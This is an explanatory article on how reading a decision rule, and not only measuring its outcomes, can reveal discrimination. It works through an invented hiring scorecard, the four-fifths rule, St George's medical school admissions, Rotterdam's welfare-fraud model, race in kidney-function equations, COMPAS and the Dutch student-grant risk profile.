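# Using explanations of decision rules to detect discrimination and disparate impact

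## What does it mean to look for discrimination in a decision rule?

Employers, lenders, welfare agencies and hospitals often sort people with a decision model, meaning a formula, scorecard or trained computer system that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. An employer may use one to choose whom to interview, and a welfare office may use one to pick claims for a fraud check. Many lawyers, campaigners and officials want organisations to explain how their models work, often so that people can see whether a model discriminates. Inspection means judging a model by reading its rules, or an explanation of them, without measuring its results. What inspection can find depends on what counts as discrimination and how much of the model the reader gets to see.

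### An invented scorecard

Suppose a call centre receives more job applications than its staff can read. It gives each applicant points according to the table below and interviews everyone who reaches 60.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Finished high school | 20 |
| Previous customer-service work | 6 for each full year, up to 30 |
| Passed a typing test | 25 |
| No gap of more than six months between jobs in the past five years | 15 |
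| Lives within ten miles of the office | 10 |

The facts on the left are the model's inputs and the points are its weights. The figure of 60 is the cut-off. A decision rule is any stated relation between the inputs and the result, including the cut-off. The whole model fits on one line:

score = 20*d* + 6*y* + 25*t* + 15*g* + 10*n*, with an interview if the score is at least 60

Here *y* is the applicant's full years of experience, capped at five. Each other letter equals 1 if the applicant meets the condition and 0 if not. Take an applicant who finished high school, has two years of experience, passed the typing test, spent a year out of work and lives fifteen miles away. The total is 20 + 12 + 25 = 57, so the company turns this applicant down.

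The company derived the weights from its records of past employees, based on which facts were associated with staying at least twelve months. Staying that long is the target variable, the quantity that the model predicts. The table does not show it, although every number in the table depends on it. If the company had chosen customer ratings instead, the same records might have produced quite different weights.

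Real scorecards work the same way. In traditional credit scoring, the lender assigns points to facts about the consumer, adds them up and decides based on the total. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) uses this as its example of a scoring system older than machine learning. With machine learning, software finds the weights, or far more intricate relations, in a large set of examples. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) simulates a lender that uses machine learning to predict the probability of default from characteristics of the loan and the borrower, then uses that prediction to set the price of credit.

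### Two legal meanings of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. For American employers, the main list is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. None of these appears in the call-centre table.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A clear example would be the company taking ten points off every woman's total. Adding the line about employment gaps in order to keep women out would also be disparate treatment, even though the line does not mention sex. Lawsuits therefore tend to focus on the employer's reasons. Under the procedure that the Supreme Court laid down in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), as Selbst and Barocas summarise it, the employee presents initial evidence of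 discrimination, the employer answers with a nondiscriminatory reason, and the employee may then try to prove that this reason is a pretext.

A facially neutral rule is one whose wording mentions no protected characteristic. Such a rule has a disparate impact if it disproportionately burdens a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Disparate impact is unlawful where the law recognises such a claim and the rule lacks sufficient justification. European lawyers make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

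The American doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Black employees at one of the company's generating plants challenged a requirement that workers have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to enter certain jobs that only white employees had previously held. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirement and held that without such a purpose the Act allowed it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the judgment.

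The facts of the case closely resemble those of a modern screening tool. White applicants met the requirements far more often than Black applicants did, and the Court connected the gap to the inferior schooling that segregation had given Black people. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether a diploma or a test score was related to doing the work well. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the workforce overall. Employees with neither qualification continued to perform satisfactorily in the departments concerned. The company had offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court took this as a sign of good intent but still rejected the requirements, holding that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

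A three-step test grew from this decision:

1. The person who brings the claim shows a disparity: a particular practice falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The employer offers a business justification, by showing that the practice is related to the job.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or policy that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

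*Griggs* itself contains the first two steps, and it put the burden of the second on the employer. In the call-centre case, suppose that women more often have a gap in employment because more of them have left work to care for children. The company would have to show that the gap line helps identify people who can do the job. If it did, a claimant could reply that the scorecard predicts just as well without the line.

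### Putting a number on a disparity

The usual calculation for the first step comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines with three other agencies. One of them, the Justice Department, declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable result. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Say that 120 men and 80 women apply to the call centre, and that 60 of the men and 28 of the women reach the cut-off:

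- selection rate for men: 60 ÷ 120 = 50%
- selection rate for women: 28 ÷ 80 = 35%
- impact ratio for women: 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The call centre's ratio is below 0.80, and the centre would have needed to pass 32 women to reach that threshold.

The EEOC treats four-fifths as a rule of thumb, with exceptions. With small numbers, a low ratio may mean little. If six men and five women apply, and three men and one woman pass, the ratio is 0.40, but one more woman passing would raise it to 0.80. With large numbers, a ratio above four-fifths can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the pass rates are 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90, but the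 gap is about seven standard errors, too large to plausibly attribute to chance. In the call centre's case, the gap is about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly four times in a hundred. The ratio may also fail to reflect a problem if an employer discourages one group from applying, because the calculation excludes people who never apply.

For the second step, the guidelines call for validation, a study of whether the selection procedure is related to the job. The employer can show that scores correlate with later job performance, that the content of a test is representative of the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. Evidence that is good enough to support a pass mark may be too weak to support ranking applicants. For the third step, an employer choosing between two procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with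 less adverse impact, and should look for such alternatives as part of the validity study.

This scheme is the same whether a clerk or a computer adds up the points. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the agency when it issued that document, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the one question about any screening device under the Act has always been whether it measures what the job requires.

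### How much of the model a reader gets to see

"Explaining a model" can mean disclosing different things. The fullest disclosure is the model itself, including its inputs, weights and cut-off. With the call-centre table, a reader can work out what the company would do with any applicant. A reader who also had records of a few thousand applicants could run them all through the formula and count the results, although this goes beyond inspection into measurement. For a computer system, the equivalent would be the code and everything the software learned from its examples, which few people outside the field could use.

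A summary of the logic gives less information. The company might publish that it considers schooling, experience, typing, continuity of work and distance from the office, and that the first three can earn the most points. A reader would then know roughly how the model works but couldn't calculate the rejected applicant's 57 points. European data protection law has a provision of this type, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

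Summaries of a decision rule can also be uninformative or wrong. Selbst and Barocas give the example of a real credit scorecard that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had lived there for between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those with up to three years and five months got 27. The score didn't return to 39 until seven and a half years. The summary "we consider length of residence" would be true but tell applicants almost nothing, and "longer residence helps" would be wrong for the first few years. The full schedule is accurate, but most applicants would not know how to use it.

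The narrowest disclosure is an explanation of why one person got a particular result. American lenders have long given such explanations when they refuse credit, often by choosing from a standard list of reasons such as "length of employment" or "no credit file". Even with a simple model, there may be several correct explanations. The applicant who scored 57 would have passed with one more year of experience (63 points), with a home nearer the office (67) or without the gap in employment (72), so the company could name any of these as the reason. Taylor imagined the extreme case, in which an applicant misses a credit cut-off by one point and the lender could fairly give every factor in the model as a principal reason for the refusal.

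Explanations of single decisions have a more basic limit for detecting disparate impact, which Selbst and Barocas point out in discussing credit notices. The applicant learns about one outcome, but not how often the lender refuses other people of the same race or sex. Without the weights, the applicant cannot even make an informed guess.

### Why people want explanations

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons why people call for explanations, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

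Some believe organisations owe people explanations as a matter of respect. They fear the situation in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, where a faceless bureaucracy decides a man's fate and he never finds out why. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggests that respectful procedure matters to people apart from the result, since they may accept an unfavourable outcome more readily if they think the process treated them fairly. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has inherent value, but they note that this value gives little guidance on what sort of explanation to provide or how much accuracy to give up for it.

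Others want explanations that help a person get a better result next time. Much of the technical work on explaining single decisions has this aim, including the "counterfactual" explanation, which identifies the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have changed the decision. "Work one more year in customer service" is good advice for the applicant with 57 points, but it leaves the scorecard unexamined. Selbst and Barocas object that this approach shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who design the model to the people it rejects.

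The remaining reason is that an explanation gives people a basis for evaluating the rule. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, argues that people can debate whether it is acceptable to rely on certain traits or behaviour only if they can see which ones drive a model's results. Inspecting a rule for discrimination is this kind of evaluation. Someone who inspects the call-centre scorecard wants to know whether it should include employment gaps at all, and advice on how to score more points does not help with that. American legislators had a related hope when they required lenders to give reasons. According to a 1976 Senate report, lenders would be discouraged from discriminating if they knew they had to explain their decisions.

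### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive ones

Some obstacles to this kind of evaluation are old and have little to do with computers. For example, a company can keep its model secret or publish it in a form that only specialists can read. Selbst and Barocas argue that two other properties set machine learning apart, which people often confuse with each other.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and entangled that a person cannot grasp them even with full access. The working test is whether someone can run the model in their head, or at least predict how the result will move when an input changes. The call-centre scorecard passes easily. Four mathematical features make the test harder to pass:

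- **Nonlinearity.** Equal changes in an input produce unequal changes in the score.
- **Non-monotonicity.** The score sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the input grows, like the points for residence on Taylor's credit scorecard.
- **Discontinuity.** A tiny change in an input makes the score jump.
- **High dimensionality.** There are too many inputs to keep in mind together.

A model is nonintuitive when a reader can follow its rules but cannot find a sensible reason for the relationships they rest on. Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Since the call centre wants people who will stay, it might add a sixth line to its table that gives ten points for applying through such a browser. The model would be barely more complex, but most readers would not see why the choice of browser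 should be related to staying in a job. Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" for relationships that people cannot assess by intuition, as distinct from results that are surprising until someone explains them or that are the opposite of what people expect.

A model can be both inscrutable and nonintuitive, in which case people have to understand its rules before they can ask whether the relationships in them make sense. Readers need a usable description of the rules to overcome inscrutability, and an account of why the rules are what they are to overcome nonintuitiveness. Selbst and Barocas argue that most laws and technical methods supply only the description and leave readers to rely on intuition for the rest. For example, a reader can see from the scorecard that the browser line is worth exactly ten points, but cannot tell whether it picks out diligent applicants or merely younger ones.

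## Which faults can be seen by reading the rules?

Some discrimination sits in the wording of a rule, where a reader can find it without the records of a single applicant. Suppose someone adds one of these lines to the call centre's scorecard:

| Added line | Points | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | −10 | Counts a protected characteristic against people |
| Attended a women's college | −10 | Uses a near-perfect stand-in for a protected characteristic |
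| Is called Jared | +10 | Has no conceivable bearing on whether someone can do the job |

Few readers would need statistics to object to any of them. The line about colleges takes a little more thought, because most women never attended a women's college and would not lose points under it, but nearly everyone who did lose points would be a woman. The law review article *Automating Discrimination* describes a hiring tool that Amazon developed and later abandoned. Amazon built the tool from résumés it had received, mostly from men, and the tool marked applicants down for the word "women's", as in "Women's Soccer Team", and for all-women's colleges.

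A résumé screener supposedly treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the best predictors of success in a job. Writers on hiring software often repeat this story, for example on the labour-law blog OnLabor and in *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. It goes back to Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer, who told it to the news site Quartz in 2018. One of his clients was considering the screener, asked what it rewarded, and decided against it after an audit turned up the two factors. Girouard named neither the client nor the vendor, so outsiders cannot check the story. It does fit his advice that employers use "glass box" tools, whose factors are easy to explain.

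### The admissions program at St George's

The clearest case of discrimination visible in a program's rules comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wanted to save the labour of reading applications. The school received 2,000 to 2,500 a year and rejected about three-quarters of them on paper. Around 70% of the people it interviewed got an offer, so most applicants' chances depended on the paper screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them, hoping that it would also make the choices more consistent. In 1979 the staff and the program graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

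The national application form had no question about race, so the program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" by name and place of birth. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by about three on average. The program had two of the faults in the table above, because it counted sex directly and used name and birthplace as a stand-in for race.

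Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school who had long worked on discrimination, recalls finding this out by chance in November 1986. He passed an open door while an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. Higher scores were worse. When Collier asked Evans to mark the current applicant as male and Caucasian, the score was 19, and when the same applicant was marked as female and non-Caucasian, it was 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the white man and reject the non-white woman. The gap of 18 equals the sum of the two weights, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as deductions rather than additions.

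Collier and a fellow lecturer, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the commission had proved the bias (Hansard, 1988). *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reported that each year the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

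Anyone who read the weights could see the discrimination, but someone who looked only at the student body would have concluded that the school was fair. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains this by clearing, the process that fills leftover places once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian students who got in, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Many had missed out in the ordinary round and then got the grades. Comparing interview rates might have exposed the problem, but the application forms did not record race.

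The fault was easy to see, but readers also had to recognise it as a fault and be willing to act. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When other staff noticed that names and birthplaces affected the scores, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

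Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program had introduced no new bias, because Franglen had adjusted it until it matched what the staff were already doing. But it put their habits into a form that an inquiry could read. Where people chose without a written rule, researchers had to study the results instead. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* covered 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in, even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination.

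### Reading a list of 315 inputs

Nobody could read Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model the way the commission read Franglen's program. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Each year it selected those with the highest scores for investigation, about a thousand people on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

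Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an examination of the model in 2023. After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, the city had handed over the source code, the list of inputs and the trained model. It had also accidentally released the training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what the reporters found and how they found it.

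The list of 315 inputs is enough to support several objections. It includes sex, a protected characteristic. About 20 inputs concern language, and the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights had found that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Another input recorded caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, which has no obvious connection with fraud. One field stored the language a person spoke as a number. For many people this was 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and these people were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

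The list does not show whether each input raises or lowers the score, or by how much. The model had 500 decision trees, each a branching series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. To find the effect of sex, the reporters made two copies of the training data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They changed nothing else and compared the scores. They did the same with other inputs, and counted people as flagged if they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

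| Input | Why a reader might object | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Protected characteristic | People were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as women than as men |
| Command of Dutch | Stand-in for origin | People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch than with good Dutch |
| Having children | Burden on parents | Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of nearly 1.7, but changing parenthood alone gave only 1.09 for one child |
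| Being single | Close to marital status, which Dutch equality law protects | Little effect, though the length of a person's relationship mattered |

So some objectionable inputs mattered a great deal, and at least one hardly mattered. Changing the input for sex also revealed an effect that a count of results could have hidden. Women in the training data scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing sex alone made a difference of almost 0.02, because other facts about these women partly offset the effect of sex. In artificial records that the reporters built to resemble the real ones, men were slightly more likely than women to land in the high-risk group, even though being female still raised a person's score.

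Neither reading the rules nor running these tests could show whether the scores were justified, because the reporters never learned which people in the data had committed fraud. They therefore could not tell whether the model was equally accurate for men and women. They did find that age was by far the most influential input, with young people scoring highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the sample, although this age group made up about 7% of recipients. The rule that penalised young people was therefore based on very few of them, which reading the rule would not reveal.

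Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

### A race term in a published formula

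A questionable term can also stay in public view for decades. Healthy kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is difficult, so doctors estimate it from the patient's blood creatinine level, age and sex. A lower estimate indicates worse kidney function. From 1999, the equations widely used in the United States also included race. Their developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this a misconception unsupported by evidence.

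The equation that researchers introduced in 2009 worked like this:

estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex

A higher estimate suggests better kidney function, but it put Black patients at a disadvantage because of a cut-off outside the equation. In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with identical results did not, because the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159, raising it to 20.9. To qualify, the Black patient's result before the multiplication had to fall to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159).

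That gap could mean a long delay. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* calculated estimates for a group of Black patients with and without the race term. Without it, the median time for the estimate to fall below 20 was 1.9 years shorter.

In 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended a new equation, published in 2021, whose developers had refitted all the weights without race. Simply deleting the multiplier from the old equation would have left every other weight unchanged. The national transplant network, OPTN, banned race-based estimates for new registrations from July 2022. From January 2023 it also had hospitals search the records of Black patients already on the list and credit them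 with the waiting time they had lost.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect of this correction in a paper published in March 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the figures. Of 56,344 Black candidates, 21,119 were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes at the time could have contributed, but the correction is the most likely cause because the rate jumped only among Black candidates.

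The argument for keeping the term is that it makes estimates more accurate. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimates it in others, for whom the 2009 equation was more accurate. An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, for example if a doctor reduces the dose of a drug that the patient could tolerate. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists drug dosing among the concerns people raised during the debate, along with how to apply a "Black" multiplier to patients of mixed race.

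Comparisons with measured kidney function do not all point the same way:

- *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate function in Black people. In one of the studies it covered, however, simply deleting the term from the 2009 equation produced an average underestimate of 12.3 units.
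- The study that found the 1.9-year difference also found that the term made estimates worse near the transplant cut-off. Earlier work on the same group of patients had found that it made them better across the whole range.
- In an English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black people than in white people. Yet removing the Black factor from the older equation did not significantly reduce accuracy in Black people.

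The same English study found no sign of a difference between ethnic groups for equations that included cystatin C, a protein in the blood that also reflects kidney function. Wider use of that test would avoid much of the dispute. The available evidence does not show that the race term was accurate where it did most harm, which was where a slightly high estimate could make someone lose years of waiting time. Hospitals are still adopting the new equation, and a panel of clinicians in McGovern (2026), *From Equation to Equity*, described the adoption as uneven. A growing number of medical specialties have also moved away from other race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

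### When leaving sex out misstates the risk

Unlike the kidney equations, some rules that contain a protected characteristic may not wrong the people they apply to. For example, men reoffend more often than women on average, and a model that predicts reoffending but ignores this difference can overstate the risk that women pose.

Suppose 1,000 defendants, 800 men and 200 women, have identical criminal records, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women go on to reoffend. That makes 320 men and 40 women, so a model that cannot use sex gives everyone a risk of 36%. This is slightly too low for the men and far too high for the women. If the court treats anything above 30% as high risk, it will classify all 200 women as high risk, although their actual rate is 20%. Adding sex to the model would correct this. Some simulations of other kinds of decisions also show that including a protected characteristic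 can reduce the disparity between groups.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had considered, among other things, his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis objected that the tool took his sex into account. The court replied that a tool that does not distinguish between men and women will misclassify both. It reasoned that if including sex makes the scores more accurate, doing so serves defendants and the justice system rather than a discriminatory purpose.

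The decision leaves open whether the score's use of sex violated the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the Constitution that most directly restricts official distinctions by sex. Loomis argued only that the score violated his right to due process. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which he cited, the U.S. Supreme Court had used the clause to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics about young men and drinking, but the Court held that loose generalisations about groups were not enough. The Wisconsin court also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge actually relied on his sex.

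People can also object to the use of sex on moral grounds, even if it makes the scores more accurate. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom the Wisconsin court quotes, observes that if a tool includes sex, men will always receive higher scores than otherwise identical women. In the invented example, 60% of the men never reoffend, yet each of them gets a higher score than a woman with the same record because of what other men do. Someone who thinks a sentence should depend only on a person's own conduct will object to this, and has reason to object to many other inputs unrelated to conduct, such as age.

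Even the direction of the effect was uncertain in Loomis's case. He contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise men's scores. The state replied that the tool used the same questions for men and women and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If women's raw scores are usually lower, ranking by sex would instead raise women's scores relative to men's, because a woman who gives the same answers as a man will rank higher among women than he does among men. The two sides could not settle this because the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it calculated the scores.

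## Can a neutral rule's disparate impact be read from its wording?

The admissions program at St George's took account of sex, name and birthplace, and anyone who read its weights could see that. The wording of a facially neutral rule does not show its disparate impact. A reader can work out from the wording which applicants would pass, but the impact also depends on how many people in each group can meet the requirements, and the rule does not contain that fact about the population.

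### One scorecard in two towns

Suppose an employer gives applicants one point each for unbroken employment, living near the office and having a degree, and interviews everyone with at least two points. The selection rate of any group *g* is then:

selection rate of *g* = Σ*ₓ* 1[*f*(*x*) ≥ *t*] · P(*x* | *g*)

Here *x* is one possible combination of facts about an applicant, *f*(*x*) is the score for that combination, and *t* is the cut-off. The term in square brackets is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if not. P(*x* | *g*) is the share of group *g* that has the combination, so the formula adds up these shares for all the combinations that pass. The employer's rule supplies *f* and *t*, but P(*x* | *g*) depends on who applies.

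In town 1, 80% of the applicants in group A have unbroken employment, 50% live nearby and 50% have a degree. In group B the figures are 50%, 30% and 50%. In town 2, group A's figures are the same, but group B's are 70%, 50% and 50%. We assume the three facts are independent within each group, so multiplying the shares gives the frequency of each combination.

| Combination that passes | Group A, both towns | Group B, town 1 | Group B, town 2 |
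|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Unbroken employment and nearby, no degree | 20% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Unbroken employment and degree, not nearby | 20% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Nearby and degree, gap in employment | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| **Selection rate** | **65%** | **40%** | **60%** |
| **Impact ratio** | | **0.62** | **0.92** |

The same rule falls well short of the four-fifths threshold in the first town and easily meets it in the second. A reader could not tell from the scorecard which town it was used in.

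The cut-off is also part of the rule's wording, and its effect is just as hard to read. If the employer in town 1 kept the same three criteria but required only one point, 95% of group A and 82.5% of group B would pass, a ratio of 0.87. If it required all three points, the rates would be 20% and 7.5%, a ratio of 0.375.

Even someone who knew how common each fact was in each group could not always work out the result, because it also depends on how often the facts occur together in the same person. In group B of town 1, the shares of people with each fact are 50%, 30% and 50%. If we drop the assumption that the facts are independent, the selection rate can change while these shares stay the same. If people with one of the three facts tend to have exactly one other, up to 65% of the group can reach two points, and the disparity disappears. If the facts are concentrated in a few people who have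 all three, the selection rate can fall to 15%.

Readers usually know something about the population. Someone who knew that group B had more career breaks could guess the direction of the disparity in town 1, but not its size. If a rule has several criteria, even the direction may be unclear, because different criteria may favor different groups.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023 a Dutch government agency used a rule almost as simple as this one. DUO, which administers student finance, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home, so DUO gave every recipient a risk score to help decide whose address to check. More than 350,000 students received one, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, who also give the full points table.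 The calculation was:

score = *E* × (*D* + *M*)

*E* depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. *D* ranged from 5 to 120 and was generally higher for younger students and for those who lived closer to their parents. *M* added up to 30 points for certain mismatches in the ages on record. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. If it did not know the distance to the parents, the score was 0 and the student went into a separate "unknown" category. For a student aged 19 or 20 with no mismatch, some of the scores were:

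| Distance from parents | Lower vocational | Higher vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 50–500 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

Anyone can read this table without technical training, and nothing in it refers to ethnicity or migration. Officials chose the criteria in 2010 based on experience and common sense, and refined the weights using data on 934 students. These details come from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), the first of two reports that DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

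The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the education ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might produce bias. The ministry later conceded that there had been earlier signals of unwanted effects and that neither it nor DUO had done enough about them. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not, but nobody seems to have asked about indirect discrimination.

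The suspicion came from people who saw the results. In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the newsroom Investico reported what they had learned from 32 lawyers who defended students against DUO (Dutch News, *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*, 2024). Of 376 students in these cases, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background, although students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked. The minister stopped the profiling at once, and DUO switched to random checks.

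Better figures came almost a year later. The consultancy PwC used postcode-level migration statistics and found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrant residents more often than the profile alone would predict. On that basis, the minister announced on 1 March 2024 that there had been indirect discrimination, and apologised. It took until May for Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to link DUO's records to data on where students and their parents were born.

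Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses the linked data. In 2014, students with a non-European background (born outside Europe or with a parent who was) made up 22% of grant recipients but 36% of those labelled high risk. They were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get that label.

The disparity grew much larger in the next step, when DUO staff used the list of scores to select students for home visits by hand. They were 6.2 times as likely to pick a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Their instructions told them to skip student houses and to look for things such as registration with relatives or close to the parents, so distance from the parents affected both the score and the selection. Students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times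 the average. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, although the lists did show names. Most of the disparity arose in this manual step, which can't be seen in the profile's numbers.

### The same profile five years later

The linked data also cover 2019, and the population changed between the two years while the profile stayed the same. From 2015, new students in higher professional education and at university could no longer get the grant, so by 2019 most recipients were in vocational education. The percentages below are calculated from Algorithm Audit's counts.

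| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 248,650 | 50,230 |
| Labelled high risk, non-European background | 28% | 29% |
| Labelled high risk, everyone else | 14% | 30% |
| **Ratio** | **2.0** | **0.9** |
| The same without the "unknown" category, non-European background | 37% | 48% |
| The same without the "unknown" category, everyone else | 16% | 34% |
| **Ratio** | **2.3** | **1.4** |

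This is a real case of what happened in the two-towns example. Among all recipients, the rate for students with a non-European background hardly changed, but the rate for all other recipients doubled because most of the university students who had kept it low were gone. As a result, a two-to-one disparity became a slight difference in the other direction.

A test of only the 2019 high-risk label across all recipients would have found nothing wrong, yet staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check. The overall figure also masked differences within this group. Many students who had themselves migrated were in the "unknown" category because DUO did not know their parents' address. Students born in the Netherlands to a parent from outside Europe were over-represented in the high-risk categories in both years.

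### Choices in an outcome test

Outcome testing, which compares a model's results across groups, can detect disparate impact that a rule's wording doesn't reveal. But the tester has to make several choices, and the DUO figures show how much the test's result can depend on them.

A disparity can be measured by comparing either the people who bear a burden or the people who escape it. The impact ratio in American employment law compares rates of the favourable result. In 2014, 72% of students with a non-European background avoided the high-risk label, against 86% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.84, so the profile would have passed the four-fifths rule. Home visits would also have passed, with a ratio of about 0.97, because only about 1% of students were selected for one. When a burden is rare, nearly everyone in every group escapes it, and the ratio stays close to 1 however unevenly the burden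 falls. For fraud checks, it makes more sense to compare the shares of each group who are flagged or visited.

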